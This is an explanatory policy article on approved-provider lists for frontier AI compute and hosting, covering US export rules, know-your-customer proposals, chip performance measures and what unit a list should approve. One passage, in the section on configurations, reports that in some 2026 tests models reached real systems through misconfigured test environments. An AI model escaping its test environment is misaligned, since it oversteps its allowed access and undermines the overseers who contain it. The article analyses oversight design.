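# Approved-provider lists for the compute and hosting of frontier AI

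## What an approved-provider list is

An approved-provider list names those who may supply something or carry out an activity, and anyone else is excluded or must ask for individual permission. In frontier AI (the most capable models at any given time), the activity is supplying, housing or running the specialised chips that companies use to build their models and answer their users. The largest models need tens of thousands of these chips in a data centre, which few firms can afford. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that suppliers of computing power are a promising place for government oversight because so few customers buy at that scale.

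The United States keeps a short approved-provider list for the United Arab Emirates (UAE). An American seller can ship a thousand advanced AI chips to Core42, an Emirati AI company on the list, without a licence. If a Dubai company that is not on the list places the same order, the seller must first apply for a licence and wait for a decision. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the US Commerce Department, set these terms in *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, a Federal Register rule that took effect on July 10, 2026. BIS rewrote many of its chip controls that November but kept this exception for pre-approved buyers, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

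### The five parts

Five things decide how that sale goes, and any approved list has to settle all of them.

An approved-provider list governs specific acts, in this case the export of advanced chips and servers to the UAE, and their re-export or transfer from one holder to another inside the country. A list of approved exports may not cover renting out the chips by the hour or running a model on them.

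Then there is the unit that an entry names. The UAE list mostly names companies: two Emirati ones, G42 and Core42, and eight American ones, among them Microsoft, Oracle and OpenAI, whose subsidiaries it also covers. It takes in the UAE's government agencies as a class, though not state-owned corporations or government contractors. The exception holds only if the final recipient of the goods and all the end users are on the list, so a seller cannot use Core42 as a front door for somebody else. (Whether a list ought to name companies at all, and not buildings or technical configurations, is a live dispute.)

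The criteria for getting on a list can be tight or loose, and BIS's are loose. BIS weighs each applicant against US national security and foreign policy interests, including the applicant's "compliance capabilities and track record", so a company cannot tell in advance whether it will pass. BIS's 2024 scheme for approved data centres, which it abolished in November 2026, had a more definite test. *Export license exception expanded*, by Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes stringent requirements that a data centre had to meet up front, including high standards of physical and cyber security.

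The listing body decides which providers are approved. For the UAE, this is the Secretary of Commerce, who consults the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to rule on a request and must make sure the applicant is notified within five days after that. A non-government body, such as an industry association or a large customer, could also keep a list and enforce it by contract.

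A UAE company on the list can receive chips without a licence, while others can still get them but need a licence, which is slower and less certain. BIS warns that approval does not lift its separate restrictions on particular end uses and end users, so a seller who knows that the chips are bound for a prohibited use still needs a licence. Approval can also expire. The entries for G42 and Core42 lapse on April 6, 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise.

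### What it is easily confused with

A blacklist allows sales to anyone it doesn't name, so a newly founded company can buy without the prior approval that an approved-provider list requires. The US Entity List, for example, names foreign parties to whom exports need a licence that BIS usually refuses. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* explains that chip factories need a BIS licence before they may send chips to certain parties on the list. The United States uses both blacklists and approved lists.

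When each transaction needs a licence, officials must approve every sale separately. American sellers of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China have had to apply this way since January 2026, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Among other things, they must certify that shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half of what they sell for use in the United States, and an independent American laboratory must test samples from the shipment. With an approved-provider list, officials do most of the checking once, in advance, on the recipient, and do not review each later sale.

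A register records information about providers without approving them. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there will have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Disclosing this information does not amount to government approval.

A certificate is a finding that a provider meets a standard, and by itself it may have no legal effect. A cloud company can hold one under ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, and its customers are free to ignore it. A rating gives a grade, as when a credit agency grades a data-centre operator's bonds, and readers decide what to do with it. Either can become an approved list, without any change to the document, when someone attaches a consequence to it. Quite often that is someone other than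 the certifier or rating agency. If a bank forbids its traders to buy bonds below a certain grade, the agency's table becomes that bank's list of approved borrowers.

### From the chip to the user

The UAE sale had a seller and a buyer, but many more parties stand between a chip and, for example, a hospital clerk who types a question into an AI system.

A designer such as Nvidia designs the chip, a factory called a foundry makes it, and often a separate firm packages it. (A second American approved list applies at this stage. Holland & Knight report that since November 2026 foundries and packagers have needed a licence to transfer certain advanced chips unless the designer is "approved" or "authorized", and that designers with headquarters in Israel, for instance, cannot qualify as "authorized".) The chip owner buys the chips inside finished servers. It needs a building with a great deal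 of electricity and cooling, and may rent space from a data-centre landlord that owns no chips. A cloud company rents out time on the machines. A model developer uses that time to build and run a model, and the hospital, as the customer, pays for the answers. Lenders may also be involved. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) addresses its advice to firms that "own, operate, finance or supply hardware to" data centres, and any of these can be a different company.

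Two roles in this chain matter most for approved lists. A compute provider supplies computing power on AI chips to others, by renting it out or by running the data centre. A host runs the machines on which a model is stored, built or made available to users. One firm often does both, but definitions differ on borderline cases. Heim and colleagues also count firms that use the computing power only themselves, such as Meta, as compute providers, since an AI company could otherwise escape the rules by calling its use internal. They leave out services that only offer customers a finished model. A list of approved hosts would presumably have to include those services, because the model is on their machines.

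Companies often fill more than one role. Google designs its own AI chips, trains its Gemini models on them and is to supply up to a million of them to serve Anthropic, a rival developer that also runs its Claude models on more than a million chips designed by Amazon (Peake, *AI Chip Architectures*). OpenAI now has its own chip, Jalapeño, which it runs alongside general-purpose processors from AMD (Roach, 2026, *OpenAI’s Jalapeño ASICs are deployed alongside AMD EPYC ‘Turin’ CPUs as hosts*). ("Hosts" in that title are the processors that work with the AI chip, a different sense from the one used here.) A list that admits "OpenAI" may therefore be admitting a chip designer, a chip owner, a model developer and a host in one entry.

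Renting causes the most trouble for a list of chip recipients. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) defines remote access as using the computing power of chips in another company's data centre, usually for rent, without receiving the hardware, software or technology. BIS had long advised that its export rules did not cover such sales because none of these reached the customer, so a company that could not buy the chips could use them in a third country. In November 2026 BIS began to require a licence when a data centre supplies more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China and other restricted countries. It also expects sellers to find out who the data centre's customers are and who controls them.

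### Training, serving and the weights

Developers use the chips to train models and to serve them. In training, they repeatedly run enormous amounts of text and other data through a model and adjust its internal numbers until its outputs are good enough. This takes a great many chips working together for weeks or months. In serving, also called inference, the host loads the finished model onto chips and computes an answer to each request, for as long as the model has users. One request needs very little computing power, but millions of them need a lot, and hosts often spread the work over many sites.

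The internal numbers are the model weights. They are what the developer has paid for, and whoever copies them has the model. A trillion weights, each stored in 16 bits, take up two terabytes, which fits on a single ordinary disk drive.

Theft of weights is worse than most thefts of data because the developer loses control over how the model is used. A developer can monitor users, refuse certain requests and close accounts only while the model runs on machines that the developer or its host controls. A thief with a copy can run it elsewhere and train it further until it no longer refuses anything, and the developer cannot get the copy back. Since a host must have the weights on its machines to serve the model, every additional host is another place to steal them from. Heim and colleagues consider keeping weights safe one of the main services that a compute provider can perform.

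Someone who steals a model's weights still needs chips to run them, so it matters who has access to computing power. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, a November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justifies its controls by the ways computing power could be misused, such as to develop better weapons of mass destruction or carry out coordinated cyber-espionage. (The rule uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, where earlier rules used AI, because an executive order changed the term.) The rule also removed an export control on model weights that dated from January 2025 and that BIS had never enforced.

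An approved list can serve two purposes. One is to keep computing power away from certain users, which mostly requires the listing body to know who owns the provider and who its customers are. The other is to keep weights safe on the machines of legitimate users, which requires it to know about the provider's physical security, networks and staff. A provider that does well on one might do badly on the other.

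### How the rules measure computing power

American export rules measure a chip's power by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its peak speed in teraflops (trillions of calculations per second) multiplied by the number of bits in each number it calculates with. A chip that reaches 300 teraflops on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800. Under the technical note reprinted by Gomsa (2026), a customs firm, the highest TPP counts if a chip gives different results at different bit lengths. The speed must also be the one for "dense" matrices, the tables of numbers in which the chip cannot skip any zeros.

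That second condition matters because manufacturers advertise the other figure. Nvidia's data sheet for the H100, a widely used AI chip, gives 1,979 teraflops at 16 bits, with an asterisk. Lockwood explains in *peak FLOPS* that Nvidia doubles the number by assuming that two of every four values are zero, though the chip does no more arithmetic. He calculates the real figure, 989 teraflops, from the chip's 528 calculating units, each doing 1,024 calculations per clock tick at 1.83 billion ticks a second. Halving the starred figures and keeping the unstarred one gives the following for the H100.

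| Number format | Teraflops on the data sheet | Teraflops, dense | TPP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 64-bit | 67 | 67 | 4,288 |
| 16-bit | 1,979 | 989.5 | 15,832 |
| 8-bit | 3,958 | 1,979 | 15,832 |

The highest value counts, so the H100 has a TPP of roughly 15,800. Forgetting to halve gives 31,664, which would wrongly put the chip over a legal limit, because BIS will consider licences for China case by case only for chips below 21,000.

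TPP measures only a chip's peak arithmetic performance, but memory speed is often the first limit reached when serving a large model. Some rules, including the China policy and the American import duty described in a Cargo Systems Messaging Service bulletin, therefore set a memory limit as well as a TPP limit. The duty is 25 percent on chips with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500, or between 20,800 and 21,100, if their memory speed also falls in a stated range.

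For whole data centres, the rules add up the TPP of the chips to get an "aggregate TPP". The licence requirement for remote access begins above an aggregate TPP of 12 million, equivalent to 758 H100s (The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, gives about 750). That is small by the standards of frontier AI, under 4 percent of a data centre with 20,000 such chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the threshold also applies across "linked data centers", sites that share resources and balance work as a unified whole, so an operator that rents 400 H100s to Chinese companies at each of two linked sites is over it.

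## Why approve providers in advance: the argument and its objections

The argument for an approved list of compute providers and hosts has five premises.

1. Frontier models need large amounts of compute, and few operators have that much.
2. A host's conduct affects how much harm the models on its machines can do.
3. Officials can tell in advance whether a host is fit.
4. Judging each host once costs less than judging each transaction.
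5. Users of compute can't easily go to a host outside the list.

The argument needs all five. For example, if anyone can train the same model on unlisted machines, it hardly matters how good the listed hosts are. Most of the reasoning comes from two papers on what cloud companies could do for regulators, but neither proposes an approved list as such.

### The two founding proposals

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government require cloud companies to run know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which banks use to establish who their clients are and who controls them. At the time, American cloud companies did not have to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced AI chips. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on renting to Chinese customers. They argued that a government can't recall an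 exported chip, whereas a cloud company can see how much computing each customer uses and cut off access at any time.

The checks would begin once a customer's total calculations passed a threshold. A provider can work out that total from its bills, since it charges by the chip-hour. Egan and Heim suggested starting at the amount used to train models like GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train, so that only a handful of customers would be affected. The provider would watch for customers reaching, say, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, and would cut off anyone who crossed it without completing the checks. Customers would have to provide proof of incorporation, a list of directors and the identity of every beneficial owner (anyone who owns at least 25 percent of the company or exercises substantial control over it). The provider would also report "high-risk" customers to the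 government, such as those with an unclear source of funds.

Egan and Heim took the model from banking, where it worked badly at first. US regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 caused reports to rise sharply. It also increased evasion by customers, some of whom split their transactions (known as structuring) to stay under the $10,000 reporting limit.

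Under Egan and Heim's scheme, a cloud company would have duties and could face penalties, but it would not need approval to open for business. They come closest to a list when they discuss other countries. They suggest that the United States could ultimately withhold chips from nations and companies that do not adhere to the scheme, though they would try diplomacy first.

The following year, Heim and colleagues, including both earlier authors, set out four roles for providers and assessed how much of each role a provider could already perform.

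| Role | Feasible in 2024 | Not feasible in 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Securer | Keeping out opportunistic attackers, if customers also invest in security | Keeping out persistent experts with large resources |
| Record keeper | Keeping records of customers and their usage, which providers already do | None noted |
| Verifier | Identifying customers, recognising large training runs, counting calculations | Checking training data or safety tests without seeing the customer's code or data |
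| Enforcer | Closing a customer's account | Blocking a particular model without seeing code or data |

A government that relies on providers in this way needs some assurance about them. Heim and colleagues therefore proposed spot checks, and suggested that governments might license compute providers as they license operators of critical infrastructure. They also mentioned chartering, as in American banking, where a firm can't accept federally insured deposits without a charter as a bank, credit union or thrift. Licensing hosts would amount to keeping an approved list, because the register of licence holders would include everyone allowed to do the work.

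They were especially concerned about providers that belong to an AI developer or partner closely with one, because both companies gain if the provider files false reports. They wanted extra outside scrutiny of these providers, and suggested making a provider's operating licence or supply of advanced chips depend on compliance. They offered the scheme as a starting point for debate and a complement to rules for developers.

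### What lawmakers have done

The US Commerce Department had already proposed a rule along these lines in January 2024. As Heim and colleagues describe it, the rule would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of every foreign customer and to report any who trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. It did not cover American customers. Critics objected that checking every foreign customer, however small, would invade privacy and hurt American companies without doing much against cyberattacks. Commerce had not made the rule final when President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement in January 2025.

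In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have put duties directly on hosts. It would have applied to anyone operating a cluster capable of 10<sup>20</sup> calculations a second, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s. If a customer wanted enough compute to train a model that the bill covered, the operator would have had to record the customer's identity and business purpose, assess whether the customer intended to train such a model, and be able to shut down the customer's machines promptly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting among other things that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The bill's author, Scott Wiener, won a narrower law in 2025 that dropped the operators' duties. S. 5616, a Senate bill in the previous U.S. Congress, also used 10<sup>20</sup> to define a "covered data center".

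In 2026 Congress has concentrated on developers. Its main safety bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. The text published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan defines a "frontier developer" as an entity that has trained, or started to train, a frontier model with more than a set amount of computing power. A company that only rents out machines does not meet that definition, but Google would because it also develops models. Representative Scott Franklin praised the bill in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte for "focusing only on the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models".

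Trahan revised the bill in November. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that, according to her new summary, the bill would let stricter state laws survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites Politico as reporting that the new version expands incident reporting and requires audits where AI systems help build their successors. Neither account mentions any duty on hosts, but Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November.

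Other bills come no closer to an approved-provider list. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes several on data centres, which concern energy, water and emissions. It also covers a planned AI Kill Switch Act, which would require "covered entities" to keep the ability to shut down their AI systems. It is unclear whether that would apply to a host running somebody else's model. In Utah, a bill with the same 10<sup>26</sup> threshold for developers died in the state Senate after the White House wrote to oppose it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

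BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access creates something similar to Egan and Heim's scheme, but through export law. Its licensing threshold is 758 H100s, which would need about twelve years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> calculations at the 34 percent of peak speed that Heim and colleagues assume for a training run. The rule therefore covers far smaller customers than Egan and Heim had in mind, but only those from China and other restricted countries.

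### Who needs that much compute

The first premise holds well for the largest training runs. Heim and colleagues estimate that 10<sup>26</sup> calculations take around 60,000 H100s running for 90 days. That looks high, because one H100 running at 34 percent of its dense speed of 989 teraflops performs about 2.6 × 10<sup>21</sup> calculations in 90 days, so about 38,000 would be enough. Few operators can supply even that many. Egan and Heim add that customers for this much compute negotiate with a sales team, so the provider knows about them beforehand.

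But a model can be dangerous without being among the largest. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that the final training run of its V3 model took 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips and about 2.8 million chip-hours. By the same method, that is roughly 3.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, about a thirtieth of the threshold. In 2025 DeepSeek reported that turning V3 into R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, cost $294,000 and used 512 chips. These figures leave out earlier research and failed experiments, but many more companies can afford a few thousand chips than 38,000.

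Egan and Heim expected training to get cheaper and proposed lowering the threshold as it did. But a lower threshold would cover more customers and hosts, and the argument for lists depends on there being few of them. The FRONTIER Act would instead give a new Commerce official power to raise the compute threshold by rule, according to a summary of the July bill by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), which mentions no power to lower it.

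Developers can also spread training over several sites. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that large training runs needed chips in one place, but in November 2025 Microsoft announced that it had linked new AI data centres in Wisconsin and Atlanta, about 700 miles apart, so that they could train models together. This is a limited problem for a list, because one company runs both sites and can see the whole job. Heim and colleagues expect real difficulty only when a customer divides a run among several providers, each of which sees only its own part.

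Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are a bigger problem. OpenAI released one called gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, and it runs on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, such as an H100. A list of approved hosts can't do much about a user who needs only one chip. The premise therefore holds for training the newest models and for serving any model to millions of people, but not for private use of an open-weight model.

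### What a host can prevent

A host can protect the weights, turn away customers and cut off compute. For protecting the weights, the table above is fairly good evidence in favor of a list. If ordinary providers can stop opportunists but not well-resourced experts, the choice of host matters, and a developer with valuable weights should use a more secure one. But the host is only partly responsible for security. The developer controls its own staff and decides who gets access to what, so a thief can get in through the developer even when the host has done everything right.

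Many of the feared harms are unrelated to the host's security. A model's safeguards could fail and let it help a user design a pathogen, even if the data centre is secure and the customer is a reputable AI company. The host would probably not know. Some providers sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to look at a customer's data.

Mondaq's *The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* lists the incidents that large developers would have had to report under the discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act: theft of model weights or unauthorised access to them, failure of measures to reduce risk, and loss of control over a model. A good host makes the first less likely but can do little to prevent the other two, although it could switch off the machines once somebody had raised the alarm. Even that is harder where the developer is its own host,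 as Google is, because the same management would have to give the order.

### Judging a host once

An inspector can check things such as a host's locks, network design and documented ownership in advance. But the owners can hide behind shell companies, as Egan and Heim expected malicious customers to do. It's also much harder to predict whether a host will turn away a lucrative customer it has doubts about.

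Such questions can take a long time to settle. A recent example is Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company and major Nvidia customer that was accused of helping to provide restricted chips to China. Lau and colleagues, citing the *New York Times*, report that Commerce agents investigated it for months before the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. Commerce added it to the Entity List only on November 23, 2026. Lawmakers blamed Commerce for not acting sooner, so some of the delay may have had little to do with the evidence. Still, an official with only an application form would presumably have learned less than the agents did. The *Times* also found that Commerce had approved about two dozen Chinese companies as buyers or server assemblers for Nvidia's H200 chips, including some with ties to blacklisted firms or to suppliers of China's military. Either the officials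 missed these ties or they knew and approved the companies anyway, and a list maintained by the same officials would have the same problem.

The test for approval is also hard to write. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that regulators of frontier developers start with broad principles and close oversight, because many safety practices are still new and specific rules go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Regulators of hosts face a similar difficulty. They can write specific rules for physical security, which is an old field, but not for how a host should recognise a suspicious AI customer, which is a newer problem. A vague criterion such as "adequate customer checks" leaves the decision to the official's discretion. Whatever the test, a host's standards can also fall after it passes.

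If nobody made mistakes, listing a host would be cheaper than reviewing each sale to it whenever F is less than nT. Here F is the cost of inspecting the host thoroughly, n is the number of sales to it before the next inspection, and T is the cost of reviewing one sale, including what the delay costs an honest buyer. If an inspection costs $500,000, a review costs $20,000 and the host makes 100 purchases, the inspection costs $5,000 per sale and the list saves $15,000 on each one.

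Now let L be the loss when a shipment goes to an unfit host, p the share of sales on which licensing officers make that mistake, and q the share on which it happens under a list. The list is cheaper only if

F/n + qL < T + pL

If a bad shipment does $100 million of damage, the $15,000 saving is gone once q exceeds p by 0.015 percentage points, or 3 sales in 20,000. The dollar figures are invented, but with losses anywhere near that size, the saving in paperwork hardly matters and the choice depends on the error rates, which could favour either side. Inspectors who spend weeks on one host may notice things that a licensing officer never would. But one wrong approval covers all 100 sales, while a licensing officer who learns something after the third sale can refuse the fourth.

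### Keeping users to the list

A government can enforce a list on companies within its jurisdiction and on anyone who needs something it controls, which for compute means chips. Heim and colleagues discuss a "club" in which countries get advanced American chips only if they adopt the oversight scheme, much as countries must meet anti-money-laundering standards to use the US banking system freely. They warn that a club could damage the American chip industry, and that it works only while the United States and its partners stay ahead in making chips.

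Much of the world's compute is already beyond the reach of a list, or could be. A list can't recall chips that American companies have already sold abroad, and it can't control hosts that use Chinese chips. Some governments may offer looser rules to attract business, as Ireland did with low corporate taxes. Heim and colleagues also note that India, Britain and Japan were exploring more compute of their own, and might then care less about a common scheme. Nobody has a good count of the hosts, either. Egan and Heim cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide with more than 10 megawatts of capacity, of which only an unknown minority contain AI chips.

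Better tracking of chips would help. Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia has said it will require some overseas cloud companies to verify where its chips are. Such checks would make it harder for a listed host to move chips to an unlisted one, but would not show who is using them.

An imperfect list may still be worth having, because most customers have no reason to leave a good host, and moving a large training run to several obscure ones takes time and money. But the customers a list is meant to stop have the strongest reason to accept the delay and expense. Egan and Heim foresaw the same problem with KYC, and wanted providers to share information so that they could spot a customer splitting its orders among them. They noted that US antitrust law might be an obstacle.

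### Three rival instruments

Officials who license each transaction know things that no list can record, such as the size of the order, its stated purpose and what they have learned about the buyer since the last transaction. This suits large, infrequent chip sales but not cloud computing, where customers can rent machines by the hour. Licensing can also drift towards listing, because approving a large enough sale is close to approving the buyer. Licensing records described by Lau and colleagues show that Commerce had approved 150,000 chips for Tencent alone by May 2026, although none of the chips approved for Chinese buyers had shipped by then.

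KYC duties without a list put the scrutiny on the customer, who is the one likely to misuse the compute. They also let new hosts enter the market without waiting for approval, which matters in an industry that a few large companies dominate. But the government has to trust the provider to do the checks. Egan and Heim call enforcement a key challenge, because providers understand their own systems far better than a new regulator would. The two instruments combine easily, since a list adds an inspection of the provider before it starts operating, and officials can make good customer checks a condition of approval.

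Regulating developers alone allows the closest scrutiny of the model itself. Under the June 2026 draft, licensed auditors would have checked the largest developers every six months with full access to their records, staff and systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Penalties would have run up to $1 million per violation per day. A host, by comparison, sees chip-hours and network traffic. Regulating developers is clearly the better way to address failed safeguards and loss of control.

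Rules for developers do little, however, about a thief with stolen weights or a developer abroad who ignores them. They also depend on developers' cooperation. Crowell & Moring note that the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce order a developer to suspend work on a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk". If the developer refused, officials would have to turn to the host that controls the machines. They would need to know which host it was and have the legal power to give it orders, but they would not need to have approved it beforehand.

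## What gets approved: a company, a building, a configuration or a country

An official who wants a model shut down has to find its host, and when the compute is rented, several companies could count as the host. Suppose an American developer is training a model in Madrid. An Abu Dhabi investment fund owns the 4,000 chips and keeps them in a building whose landlord rents the other halls to other tenants. A small Spanish cloud firm runs the machines and pays a contractor in another country to maintain them remotely. The small firm sells all its capacity to a large American cloud company, which resells it to the developer under its own brand. The developer has a contract only with the large company and may never have heard of the other four parties.

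The case is invented, but US officials have had to write rules for arrangements like it. How an approved list would handle it depends on the listed unit, which is what each entry names. The unit can be a company, a building, a country or a configuration (a particular arrangement of hardware, software, network connections and access rights).

| Listed unit | What needs an entry in Madrid | What the listing body vouches for | What it can miss |
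| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company | The fund and the small cloud firm, and possibly the others | Ownership, management and past conduct | A badly protected building, or a careless contractor |
| Building | The landlord's building, or only the hall with the chips | Locks, guards and cabling | Who owns the chips, and who uses them from a distance |
| Configuration | The set-up of the machines and of the systems that manage them | That people can reach the machines only in approved ways | A dishonest owner or customer |
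| Country | Spain | Its laws and how well officials enforce them | A bad company in a well-run country |

### Companies

A company is the easiest unit to use, because a seller can check a buyer's name against the list. Approving a company can also cover many sites. Under the UAE rule in the Federal Register, BIS lets G42 and Core42 receive chips at any of their addresses in the country, including buildings they have yet to build. The rule's column for those addresses contains only the word "reserved".

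The rule also covers the American companies' subsidiaries, so Microsoft could presumably set up a new one in Dubai and have it approved at once. The rule does not cover G42's subsidiaries in general, and G42's entry names only one, G42 Cloud Technology.

A change of ownership should void a company's entry, and the sale of a subsidiary should end that subsidiary's cover even if its data centre runs as before. BIS has made nationality a condition for the two Emirati companies, which must reapply if they have not become US companies when their entries lapse in April 2027. A rule is harder to write for a company that keeps the same owners but cuts its security budget, since nothing in the corporate records would change.

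### Owner and operator

In Madrid, it isn't obvious which company should apply. BIS addressed this in January 2025, when it revised its scheme for approved data centres. According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the party that owns the chips should apply. The rule, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), allows for different parties to own the building, guard it, own the chips, protect the network and have access to the computing power. An applicant that could not certify everything itself had to name the other parties, and BIS could require written assurances from them. If the owner did not operate the chips, the operator needed its own approval as well.

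The fund and the small cloud firm would therefore both have had to apply. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) describes the requirement as falling on the owner and operator of the data centre, which would include the landlord, but BIS's text refers to the owner of the chips. The landlord and the contractor would only have been named in the application, and perhaps asked to sign something. On the wording of the rule, the large cloud company would not have needed approval either, although it is the only one the developer deals with.

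If the worry is that chips will end up in China, it makes sense to start with the owner, who can sell them. But an owner that is an investment fund probably has no engineers and can do little to protect a model. The operator can protect it, which is a good reason to approve the operator too. The contractor is the weak point, because someone with an administrator's password can copy the weights from another continent, and a written assurance is only a promise not to. A listing body that cared mainly about theft would want to approve the contractor separately or forbid remote administration.

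Under the UAE rule, a company that only buys the chips does not have to be on the list, so a fund that paid for chips and had them delivered to Core42 would apparently not need to be listed. BIS is stricter with buyers from China. Holland & Knight report that it interprets an existing control on chips supplied "for" a Chinese company as applying when that company buys the chips, even indirectly, or remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing power.

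### Buildings

BIS's first scheme for data centres approved particular sites. Under *§ 748.15 Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)* (2024), an approved company could use the chips only at its "own facility" and could move them within a country only to another of its approved sites. Approval in one country did not apply in another. Twice a year the company had to report its stock of chips, how it was using them and who its customers were, and US officials could inspect on site.

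Buildings suit inspectors because they stay in one place. But the fund in Madrid might not have met the "own facility" requirement, because it rents its hall. BIS's older scheme for approved recipients in China and India also accepted any facility over which the company "demonstrates effective control". The data-centre version left that phrase out, so a strict reader could conclude that it excluded rented space, which would rule out a good part of the industry.

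Shared buildings cause a second problem. If the entry covers the whole building, the listing body is also vouching for halls whose tenants it has never checked. If it covers only one hall, it leaves out the loading dock and the cable room, which all the tenants use. It is probably better to list the hall and make the landlord's security a condition of the listing.

Most changes that should void a building's entry on the list, such as a new operator, neighbour or network connection, can happen without any visible change to the building. The 2024 text handled this by requiring companies to promptly report any "material or substantive change". That rule depends heavily on what counts as "material" and on companies' willingness to report bad news about themselves.

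In January 2025 BIS made approvals less specific to individual buildings. A company from the United States or one of 18 listed countries could get a "universal" approval and build data centres almost anywhere, but it had to tell BIS 180 days before sending chips to a new one. The copy of the conditions that CustomsMobile checked in August 2026 also required 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries. BIS would publish an address for each site, but the company could choose to list its corporate address instead, which would not show chip sellers where the data centre was. There may have been a good reason to allow this, since thieves could also use a public list of data centre addresses.

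Linked sites are harder still. Suppose the small cloud firm connects the Madrid hall to a second one in Lisbon and trains the model across both. According to Morrison Foerster, the linked data centres in BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access also replicate data. If the system copies the weights to Lisbon, an inspection of the locks in Madrid does little to protect them. Whoever keeps the list would have to approve all the linked sites together, or void a site's entry when its operator links it to an unapproved one.

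The customers can also change while the building and the companies stay the same. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says that, under the November rule, chips already installed abroad can need a new authorisation if the data centre starts renting too much of their computing power to Chinese companies, directly or through an intermediary. According to Holland & Knight, BIS counts training a model on behalf of a client in China as providing access "for" that client. In Madrid, the small firm's only customer is the large cloud company, so it wouldn't know if the American developer were doing this. An approval that depends on who uses the chips therefore needs information from the far end of the resale chain.

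### Configurations

None of the American lists for AI chips includes configurations. One that did might approve, for example, clusters in which machines holding model weights cannot open connections to the internet and only named engineers can log in. Anyone who reproduced the approved set-up would be covered, so a company in Madrid would not need its own entry. But the conditions would have to bind everyone able to alter the settings, including the contractor and probably the developer.

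Events in 2026 gave a fairly strong reason to assess configurations. Developers test new models in environments meant to be isolated, so that a model can attempt something harmful without consequences. In some of that year's tests, models reached real systems because the environment was misconfigured. Approving the company would not have caught this, because its owners, staff and record were the same before and after the mistake, and a well-run company can make such a mistake in one test while getting hundreds of others right. Approving the building would not have caught it either, since the models got out over the network.

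An approved configuration might have caught the mistake if the approval had covered test environments as well as the machines that serve paying customers, and if somebody had compared the running machines with the approved design. The comparison is needed because engineers can believe in good faith that they followed the design and be wrong. Scale also makes checking difficult. At eight chips to a server, the 4,000 chips in Madrid would fill about 500 servers. Even if 99.8 percent of them matched the design, there would be one that didn't, which may be enough to cause a problem.

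The other difficulty is that configurations change often. Under the UAE rule, the Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide on a request. If a listing body took that long to decide on a change and an operator updated its software every week, four more updates would be due before the first was approved. Some of those would be security fixes, which are the worst updates to delay. A workable entry would probably lock the few settings that matter most, such as the lack of a route to the internet, and let the operator change the rest. It would not cover the fund from Abu Dhabi or the honesty of the developer.

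### Countries

A body that lists a country vouches for its laws and the officials who enforce them. BIS chose its 18 countries in January 2025 by considering whether the government had acted to stop advanced technology from being diverted and whether firms there were likely to use AI in ways that served the security interests of the United States and its allies. The list included Spain but not Portugal, so the halls in Madrid and Lisbon would have fallen under different rules even though both countries are in the European Union.

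A pure country list would only need to include Spain for all six parties in the Madrid case to pass unexamined. Under BIS's country exception, however, a company in a listed country could receive chips only if it and any ultimate parent were also headquartered in a listed country. BIS treated the owner of the chips as the recipient, so the Abu Dhabi fund would have failed, even though its chips were in Spain and a Spanish firm ran them.

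BIS has also started with countries and then distinguished between companies within them. Since November 2026 it has required licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but it exempts certain transactions with companies that have American headquarters or an American parent, as Morrison Foerster explain. In July 2026 it moved the UAE into a more trusted group of countries but kept a list of approved recipients there. Officials who start with a country seem to end up assessing companies too, because one dishonest firm can get chips out of an otherwise careful country.

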